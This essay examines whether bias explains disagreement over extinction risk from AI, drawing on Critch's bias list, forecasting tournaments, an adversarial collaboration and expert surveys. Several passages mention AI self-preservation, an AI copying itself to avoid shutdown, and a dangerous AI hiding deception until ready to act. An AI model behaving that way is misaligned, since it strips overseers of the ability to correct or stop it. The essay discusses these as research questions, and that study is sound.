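The salaries and reputations of AI developers also depend on a belief about AI, namely that it is safe enough to keep building, and developers greatly outnumber safety researchers. People who defend high risk estimates therefore argue that nearly everyone underrates the chance of catastrophe, and that safety researchers give higher figures because they know more.

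An engineer who has inspected a bridge may fear its collapse more than the drivers who cross it every day, but this doesn't show that inspecting bridges has warped her judgement. Many AI experts may, like the drivers, not have examined the danger closely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% of whom had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are.

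Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so the availability heuristic should make one seem unlikely to anyone whose job doesn't involve imagining one. People also have a strong reason to look for a flaw in the argument, because accepting a 20% chance that AI causes extinction means accepting a 20% chance that it will kill their children.

### The biases on Critch's list

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on existential risk, described several biases of this kind in a 2018 draft of *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. A prospective co-author asked him to cut the passage, fearing that academic AI researchers would know too little cognitive science, and in the end did not put their name on the paper. Critch later posted the passage as *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*. He was mainly thinking of developers who build an AI system that humanity can't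 stop and can judge its safety only by intuition. Many famous psychology experiments had failed to replicate, so he tried to choose biases that had held up.

The illusion of control is an unjustifiably high expectation of personal success. In a 1975 experiment by Ellen Langer, people who chose their own lottery ticket wanted more than four times as much money to sell it as people who were given one. Critch also cites a meta-analysis of 53 experiments, so the evidence for the effect doesn't depend on Langer's result alone. Developers with this bias would be too confident that they could control a powerful system, and would underrate the risk. A safety researcher could be just as overconfident about her own method of control.

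Optimism bias is people's tendency to think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer, get divorced or crash a car. Critch cites two meta-analyses, but one of them examined a different question, whether people who feel at risk are more likely to seek vaccination. It is also unclear how the bias applies to extinction, which would kill everyone. Critch suggests that developers may think their own system is safer than their rivals' systems, but that would lower their overall estimate only slightly. Suppose five companies each release a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the total risk about 23%. A developer who puts her own company's risk at 1%, and is right about the other four, still estimates the total at 19%. Critch also suggests that developers may be unable to believe that any disaster would reach them personally, which would matter more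 because it would prevent them from believing in extinction at all.

The mere-exposure effect makes people like something more after repeated contact with it. Critch cites a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments, which found the effect robust. Developers who use a model every day might therefore come to trust it too much. But the experiments measured liking, and a developer can like a model she knows is dangerous. Safety researchers also work with AI models every day, so this bias could lower their estimates of the risk and partly offset the effect of imagining disasters.

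Escalation of commitment means continuing to invest in a failing plan. Critch cites two reviews of the research and a cross-cultural study of software projects. A team that had spent years on a design would be slow to admit that the design was unsafe. Critch applies this only to developers, but safety researchers can become just as attached to one account of catastrophe.

The last bias is scope insensitivity, a failure to respond to how large something is. In one of the studies Critch cites, people who saw pictures of pandas offered about as much money to save four as to save one. Critch thinks this bias could make people overestimate or underestimate a risk. But the studies measured how much people value something, not how likely they think it is, and someone could correctly estimate a 10% chance of extinction and still care too little about it.

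Critch's sources date from 1975 to 2007, before psychologists began to repeat famous experiments on a large scale. A meta-analysis also exaggerates an effect if journals mostly publish the experiments that find it. These biases are probably real, but their size is uncertain, and none of the studies measured how people judge the dangers of AI.

He also saw no sign that people who overestimate the risks were holding back AI development, since AI researchers were well funded and mostly optimistic, so he focused his list on errors that would make an accident more likely. A list chosen this way can't show which biases are stronger. One reader objected that he had left out motivated reasoning, which the reader considered the most important bias, especially when the right answer is hard to work out. Motivated reasoning can push an estimate in either direction.

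### Pressure to sound unworried

Critch had seen social pressure at first hand. Even in 2018, he writes, getting academics to agree on any acknowledgement of existential risk from AI was "like pulling teeth", because they were afraid of looking weird. This was a major reason he cut his academic post to about one day a week in 2022. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes him describing an earlier form of the same caution, in which people who cared about extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism once it had become normal to talk about it.

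Researchers who use a euphemism for the risk don't change their own beliefs by doing so, but they can mislead other people. Suppose a new doctoral student and her nine colleagues all put the risk of extinction at 10%, and none of them ever mentions it. She may take their silence to mean they consider the risk negligible and, if she trusts their judgement, lower her own estimate to 2%. Newcomers to safety organisations can make the opposite mistake, overestimating how much risk their colleagues see and raising their own estimates.

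The pressure has probably eased since May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Critch noticed at least some more people taking the problem seriously afterwards.

Outsiders may also miss some of the best arguments for a high estimate because publishing them would be dangerous. Someone who realised that a deadly AI was easier to build than people think would be wise not to explain why. Anyone who relied on published arguments would then underestimate the risk. But outsiders can't tell how many such arguments exist.

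Financial interest may also keep people in the AI industry from sounding worried. *Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from nearly 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, whose guests include many prominent researchers and executives. On similar topics, the odds of reaching a pessimistic rather than a neutral conclusion were about 55% lower for technical staff from industry than for academics, and about 43% lower for industry leaders. Leaders were also more often optimistic.

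We would expect this if financial interest discouraged worry, but optimists may also be more likely to join AI companies. The figures also combine every topic from unemployment to extinction. They fit poorly with the claim that knowledge leads to concern, because technical staff know a great deal about AI. Anyone who believes that claim has to say either that these people know how the systems work but not why they might be dangerous, or that their interests outweigh their knowledge.

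### Charges of bias on both sides

Podcast guests on each side also accused the other of bias. Six contributed to an argument that complacency and denial are delaying safety work. Truong and colleagues summarise it as saying that researchers and institutions find the risks unsettling, so they censor themselves or reason their way out of worrying. Two unworried guests said that fiction about robots had taught people to fear AI. A third thought that prominent male scientists were used to being the cleverest person in the room and felt threatened by a machine that might outdo them. A fourth compared talk of doom to a new religion, saying that believers made up a mechanism whenever anyone asked for one.

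These accusations account for only 6 of about 115 arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence and 4 of about 100 on the other side. Guests mostly disagreed about what AI will do and why. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, which would let engineers add safeguards at each stage. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks that no safeguard can hold forever against a system that rewrites itself, and that humanity would get no second chance. Across all pairs of opposing guests, about 40% of the underlying disagreements were about causes and 26% about forecasts.

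Truong and colleagues make no claim about why the guests hold their views. A guest in denial could give the same argument as one who has thought the matter through.

### Why people may foresee becoming more worried

The odds that a guest reached a pessimistic conclusion were about 47% higher after the release of ChatGPT. The guests before and after the release were mostly different people, so this doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) that many individuals become more worried when they encounter a powerful new model, and that they could often have predicted this.

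Carlsmith's explanation is that gut feeling lags behind considered belief. When he first heard about AI risk in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. The arguments later persuaded him, but the danger still felt unreal. He could easily picture a nuclear war, but when he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre where he once worked, how to imagine an AI killing them, the person answered "whirling knives". He fully expected chatbots to improve fast, yet part of him was surprised when they did.

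In 2021, Carlsmith published estimates of a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI systems by then. These figures imply only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the systems exist. He soon realised that he would be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant if he faced machines that surpassed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, and his estimate more than doubled.

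Probability theory limits how far anyone should expect their estimate to move like this. If a person reasons consistently, her estimate today equals the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. Someone at 5% can't think it 60% likely that she will reach 10%, because the average would be at least 6% even if her estimate fell to zero in every other case. In general, she should see at most a 50% chance that her estimate will ever double, and at most a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. If a sceptic at 0.1% suspects that one good paper in a leading journal would move her to 1%, and thinks such a paper quite likely, she should raise her estimate now. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

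A small rise can still be predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river. She thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall there would kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell her so. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks that AGI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe should expect to worry slightly more as it gets closer. But this can't explain a jump from 8% to 50%.

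Growing fear isn't always a reliable guide to risk. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem far more likely once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't raise her estimate today to match. Carlsmith raises this objection himself and says it is a judgement call, but he generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more.

That is a good reason if Carlsmith's future self will have learned something. One of his examples suggests that his gut can move without much new information. In 2023 he opened a paper about 25 artificial characters who lived in a simulated town and had held a Valentine's Day party. He had long expected such software, but the paper still made him feel more strongly that we might be living in a simulation. He concludes that his gut had been too slow. It might instead react too strongly to vivid examples, in which case a demonstration of dangerous AI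 could push his estimate too high, as imagining a victory did for Carroll's participants.

### Predictions that could separate the views

Biases towards low estimates could be real but weaker than those towards high ones. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% risk, and a researcher's fear triples the odds she assigns while her optimism halves them. Her estimate ends up at about 14%. If her optimism cuts the odds to a fifth instead, it ends up at about 6%. Nobody has measured either effect in safety researchers. Developers might also underrate the risk while safety researchers overrate it, so proof that developers are in denial would not show that safety researchers are right.

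Each side can also dismiss the other's view as bias. A worried researcher can attribute a colleague's calm to denial, and the colleague can attribute her worry to self-importance. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* attributes its author's own former worry to self-importance. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard a worried person say that they would accept empirical arguments for concern but only theoretical ones for comfort, which means that no event could reassure them.

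Both views imply predictions that could be tested. If embarrassment keeps estimates down, AI researchers in universities should give higher figures anonymously than under their own names. If high estimates bring status in safety organisations, researchers there should give lower figures anonymously. A survey could test both predictions by choosing at random which respondents must give their names. If financial interest makes developers complacent, their confidential estimates should rise after they sell their shares or leave the industry, even if they have learned nothing new.

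Carlsmith's argument suggests another test. Sceptics and worried researchers could write down now what their estimates of the risk would be if certain things happened by 2028, such as an AI system running a laboratory unaided, or two years of close monitoring uncovering no serious deception. If one of these things happened and a sceptic's estimate rose well above the figure she had written down for it, she would have misjudged her own reaction, though this alone wouldn't show which figure was closer to the truth. If a worried researcher got the good news she had asked for and didn't lower her estimate, she would be treating evidence as the person Carlsmith overheard did. She would have to say in advance what counted as good news, because a dangerous AI might also behave well until it was ready to act.

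## Do specialists rate their own risk higher, and are they more accurate?

If working on a danger makes people overrate it, AI specialists should rate the risk from AI higher than equally careful people who work on something else. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, allows a rough check of this and of whether specialists make worse forecasts. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record on short-term questions such as who would win a foreign election. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

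The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers mixed the two groups and asked everyone to reconsider their forecasts. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own. Participants had to give reasons at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

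### Rewarding forecasts about 2100

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. Forecasters usually improve by finding out how wrong they were, but nobody can yet tell them how wrong their forecasts for 2100 are. A promise of $10 in 2100 for an accurate forecast is also unlikely to make anyone think harder today.

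The organisers set money aside to pay the most accurate forecasters on questions that would have answers by 2024 or 2030. For more distant dates, they used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave her own estimate, then guessed what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned more if her guesses were close. The idea is that she has to think carefully about the evidence herself to predict the views of careful people.

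Karger's team had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. One group made forecasts without a reward, another earned money for accuracy, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. But the answers to those questions were known within a short time, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for questions about 2100.

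The tournament paid participants nothing for their own estimates of extinction risk, which are its best-known figures. A participant could therefore use an estimate to make a point about AI without losing any prize money. The tournament also gave cash prizes to people whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful, which rewarded good arguments even if they were wrong.

### How far apart the groups were

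Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The table compares these medians with the forecasts for other dangers. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left.

| Event by 2100 | Experts on that danger | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
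| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 0.9 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% (all experts) | 1% | 6 |

The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction, though only about half as likely to cause a catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

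The medians also don't show how widely estimates varied within each group. Apart from two much lower answers, the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The gap between a typical AI expert and a typical superforecaster was much smaller than the gap between the most and least worried AI experts.

Members of the public gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI experts' median was 3%, a surprisingly small difference if years of thinking about AI catastrophe greatly inflate people's estimates. But the public's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. This was the survey in which estimates fell by a factor of about a million when people first saw the odds of other rare events, and the median for AI fell to one in 30 million. When Karger's team removed the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest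 number still on the list, so they may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely.

The team did not try this on the experts or superforecasters, so we don't know how much their answers would have changed. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already thought their views through and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

### Whether specialists single out their own field

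AI experts gave extinction from AI about eight times the probability that superforecasters did, and nuclear experts gave extinction from nuclear weapons about seven times the superforecasters' figure. So a gap this large between experts and superforecasters isn't peculiar to people who work on AI.

Karger had wondered whether experts would give higher figures for everything, perhaps because they had less practice with very small probabilities. But the experts agreed with superforecasters about natural causes, which is evidence against this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the groups gave similar answers wherever they had clear past data. Based on history, the chance of a major natural plague by 2100 is about 20%, before any allowance for modern medicine. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%. The large gaps appeared for events that have never happened,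 where forecasters have to rely on arguments. Bias can do the most damage in those cases, though specialist knowledge may also be most useful in them.

Superforecasters are a poor comparison group for testing whether people overrate the danger they study, because they differ from AI experts in much more than what they work on. Comparing experts in different fields would be a better test. Suppose AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3% and nuclear experts put it at 1%, while nuclear experts gave the higher figure for nuclear weapons. That pattern could come from bias or from better knowledge. If the two groups instead agreed about both dangers, neither could be overrating the danger it studies much more than the other group did.

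The tournament's 14 nuclear experts and 15 general experts on existential risk gave similar estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war. That counts against nuclear experts greatly overrating the danger they study. However, the general experts also study nuclear war, so they are not really outsiders, and samples this small could easily miss a twofold difference.

The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6%, so about 40 of the roughly 80 experts gave that figure or more. Only about 30 of the experts specialised in AI, so at least ten of those who gave 6% or more must have worked on something else. Working on AI can't explain their worry, although some of them may have been thinking mainly of engineered pandemics rather than AI, and pandemics could be their own field.

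Biological risk is the hardest to check. The institute's funders worried that discussing deadly pathogens might reveal dangerous information, so the organisers left the main pathogen questions out of the tournament and asked them only in a survey afterwards. As a result, participants never debated those estimates with people from other fields.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. Someone who overrated only the risk in her own field wouldn't do this. Part of the pattern may reflect the difference between experts and superforecasters. Some people probably also see the world as fragile, while others expect humanity to cope with almost anything.

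A generally gloomy mood, like the one Johnson and Tversky produced in students, could have the same effect. But gloomy experts should then also have given higher figures for asteroids and other natural causes, unless the data on those were good enough to keep mood from affecting the estimates. Karger mentioned that the risks may really be connected, which would explain the pattern without bias. If AI helps people make biological weapons, anyone who expects rapid AI progress should worry more about both.

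### Who took part

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many effective altruists worry about AI, so comparing the experts with the superforecasters partly means comparing two communities. An AI expert with no connection to effective altruism might have given a much lower estimate of the risk.

The experts may not have been experienced AI safety researchers either. Research assistants decided which of the roughly 500 applicants counted as experts by looking at their publications and work history. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, recalled that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, though he met only some of them. If he was right, the tournament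 is better evidence about people with a publication on the subject than about people who have spent ten years on it.

People also chose whether to take part. Karger suspected that some of the most worried experts didn't join because they were too busy trying to reduce the risks. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to spend time on dangers they considered negligible. If many others stayed away for these reasons, the true gap between the groups is larger than the gap measured in the tournament.

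Along the way, 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Over the same months, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. If the experts' estimate fell because they argued with sceptical outsiders, their original estimates may have partly reflected the views of the people around them. But Karger thought news about growing attention to AI safety might also explain the fall. The median could also have fallen without anyone changing their mind, if the most worried experts were the most likely to leave. Karger considered the departures a big problem for measuring changes of mind, though he worried less about their effect on the final figures.

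Other skilled forecasters were more worried than these superforecasters. In the summer of 2022, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at about 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the site attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

### Accuracy on questions that now have answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse and would have ranked near the bottom 3% of participants.

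Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on those.

Everyone underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what actually happened.

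| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were wrong too, since on average they gave about three-quarters of the probability to outcomes that didn't occur. But they expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Critics of the field would predict the opposite error, because people who exaggerate the importance of AI should overestimate its progress.

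Specialists expected more progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists may well tend to expect too much from their own field, but AI advanced faster than even they expected.

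The superforecasters' mistake about AI progress seems to explain only part of their low estimates of AI risk. In a survey after the tournament, 78 superforecasters estimated how likely extinction would be if AGI arrived by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% without that assumption. The median for the AI experts who answered the survey rose from 2% to 6%. So even if the superforecasters had been sure that AGI was coming, they would have remained far less worried than the experts, because they also doubted that it would kill everyone.

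The groups had similar expectations about many AI abilities but disagreed about their consequences. Experts expected an AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. But experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, roughly ten times the superforecasters' figure.

This helps to explain why the institute found almost no connection between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on long-term risk. The better forecasters were not significantly more or less worried about any of the dangers. If fear made people worse at forecasting in general, the most worried participants should have been less accurate. But a person can predict next year's test scores well and still misjudge the chance of extinction, so the result doesn't rule out bias in the worried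 participants' estimates of that chance.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters gave it 1%.

### Extreme forecasts and misjudged colleagues

The tournament's organisers have suggested that bias affected the forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that people with strong concerns about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were about AI in the long run. The paper suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when events were less likely to prove them wrong soon.

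The first finding has a possible explanation other than motivated reasoning. A doctor can expect a young smoker to be healthy next year and still think the smoker will probably have lung disease at seventy. Similarly, someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it surpasses humans should have ordinary forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for 2100. We would see this pattern whether or not their reasoning was sound.

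The misjudgement of other people's views is better evidence of an error, because the organisers could compare the guesses with what people said. Like Valentine's mistake about how soon others in his community expected AGI, it could push up a researcher's own estimate. But the error may also result from her high estimate, since people often assume that others think as they do.

Participants who predicted others' views best gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of AI experts on this measure put extinction caused by AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. If people who predict others' views well are also better forecasters, this is evidence for the lower figures. However, the top fifth was only five people, and the scoring may have favoured sceptics. Most participants who answered the AI questions were superforecasters with low estimates, so a sceptic could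 score well by assuming that everyone agreed with her, while a worried person who did the same would score badly. Superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were good at predicting one another, and many of them had discussed forecasts together for years.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Some critics of the tournament thought participants covered too many subjects to understand one another's arguments about AI. McCluskey wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements, but there were 59 topics. He could not get many superforecasters to look closely at why he thought recent AI progress was more than hype.

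In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other effective altruists recommended the concerned participants. For eight weeks, the two sides read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

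Both groups forecast the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, but the concerned group's figure was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Arguments may not have caused even this change. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said that policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

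Misunderstanding can't explain much of the remaining disagreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

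In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger said that the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if such a test found these abilities. They considered such a result very unlikely, but the fact that they named evidence that would change their estimate this much is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were simply in denial.

Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant areas of mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of some terrible outcome from AI within the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. Their main disagreement was about timing. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

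If work on AI risk distorted the concerned group's judgement, it probably affected their view of how soon things would go wrong more than their view of whether AI was dangerous at all. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought about what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust an argument with many steps. Either habit could mislead someone, and people could have acquired it long before they thought about AI.

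One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether people they respected would change their minds. The institute thought this was mostly reasonable, since respected colleagues usually change their minds because they have learned something, but it acknowledged that people may also adopt their friends' views.

The institute chose people because they disagreed strongly, so their failure to converge is weak evidence of how easily ordinary safety researchers change their minds. It also doesn't show which side was biased, because when two well-informed groups are 20 percentage points apart, at least one must be wrong and both could be.

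### What Tetlock's research found about experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the research that identified superforecasters and helped design the 2022 tournament. His earlier forecasting tournaments found that ordinary people could match or beat experts on some questions about politics and world events. Those questions were mostly about the next year or two, and few were about very unlikely events. Critics of AI safety sometimes credit him with a different finding, that experts consistently overestimate the risks from their own field.

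Lower accuracy doesn't show that experts overestimate danger, since an expert who was too confident that a war would not break out would also score badly. The comparison usually cited to show that superforecasters beat experts also used different methods for the two groups. An algorithm combined the amateurs' forecasts, while the experts traded in a prediction market with little activity. When amateurs used a prediction market too, they did about as well as the experts. In the 2022 tournament, taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters.

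The 2022 tournament is a much closer test of the critics' claim because it asked specialists about the dangers they study. Experts on AI and nuclear weapons gave higher risk estimates than superforecasters. But calling those estimates too high assumes that the superforecasters were right, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts on the AI questions with known answers.

Karger thought the true risk could lie outside the range between the two groups' medians. Both medians may be far too high if people can't tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million, or too low if nobody has yet thought of the most likely route to catastrophe. Even if the AI experts' 3% proved too high, we wouldn't know whether their work had raised it, because the tournament didn't record what they believed before they took up the subject.

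## Does learning about AI risk raise concern, or do worried people learn more?

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Tim Gowers (2026) recalls that before he had read much about AI risk, he avoided the subject because he was afraid of what he might conclude. If he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he didn't know how he could look his young grandson in the face without trying to reduce the risk. He had once avoided Peter Singer's book on the treatment of animals for a similar reason, after hearing that nobody could read it and go on eating meat.

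In 2026, Gowers agreed to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety. He wasn't especially worried but didn't know how worried he should be, so he started reading. He found that people had already answered the objections he used to make, and he learned disturbing details of the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. A mathematician who had moved into AI safety gave him a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, which he finished within a day. He now takes the danger more seriously, though he is too uncertain to argue for any particular view.

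Much of this looks like learning, because a good answer to an objection is a reason to drop it. But his new contacts in AI safety also influenced what he read. For years his fear of becoming worried had kept him from finding out more, so we can't assume that anxiety always leads people to study the subject.

### What AI experts know about the arguments

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey in which Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety and whether they agreed with nine statements about AI. He emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth replied. Most of the people he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers on a Cambridge fellowship that also funded his survey.

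One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, which predicts that advanced AI will try to preserve itself whatever its goals. Field writes in his summary that 21% of experts had heard of it, but his detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, which leaves 16% who knew a little.

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field found a more striking contrast for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among experts who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

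Field suggests that many sceptics are unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises, which may be true of some of them. A researcher might read why an AI system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and stop assuming that people could switch it off. But another might read the literature because he is already worried, while a colleague who considers the risks science fiction never does. A third might join a safety group and pick up its vocabulary and pessimism without examining any argument closely. The three who know the vocabulary would all tell Field that they knew the terms well and that the risks were serious, so learning, selection and exposure all predict the link he found between familiarity and concern.

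The result may also depend on very few people. Only 9% of the respondents, or about ten, worked in AI safety. Their average agreement with the statement that people overstate the risks was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics. If these ten rated their own knowledge of instrumental convergence 2.5 points higher than everyone else did on Field's scale from 0 to 4, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2, even with no relationship between familiarity and agreement among the other hundred.

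The same applies to the off switch. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 15% of them, or four people, trusted the off switch. If all ten safety researchers knew the term and none of them trusted the off switch, then four of the other 16 did, or 25%. That is still below 41%, but in a group of 16 the difference could easily be due to chance.

Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding. About half the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which means many accepted a central part of instrumental convergence without knowing its name. The most worried participants knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning, so concern did not go with technical knowledge in general.

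Field directly tested the effect of learning in one part of the survey. Each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rated the nine statements before and after reading. Three passages warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the fourth was a news story about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Because of the random assignment, earlier worry can't explain a difference between the groups.

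Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to show that any of the passages had an effect. Field thinks this may be because experts hold stable worldviews and defend them. A simpler explanation is that only 87 people got past the passages, about 22 for each one, so he could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes is too short to learn much about a difficult subject.

A university could run a stronger version of this experiment by randomly assigning some machine-learning students to a term of AI safety seminars, some to do the same reading alone at home, and the rest to take an unrelated course. Selection would not explain any difference between the groups, as long as few students dropped out. If the home readers became as worried as the seminar students, the material would probably be responsible. If only the seminar students became worried, their teachers and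 classmates would be the more likely cause, although good teaching might also have helped them understand the arguments.

### Greatest worry and estimated risk

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take part in a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) reports that 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3.4% of them named existential risk. More people named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or the effect on jobs (7.1%).

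The 3.4% is low partly because the team sorted related fears into separate categories: aligning or controlling AI (4%), superintelligent or sentient systems (2%), safety in general (1.6%) and disempowerment (1%). One person in the last category feared the "eventual disempowerment of humans", which is an existential risk if it is permanent. Together with the 3.4%, these categories cover at most 12% of the answers, and probably somewhat less because the team could assign an answer to more than one. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story".

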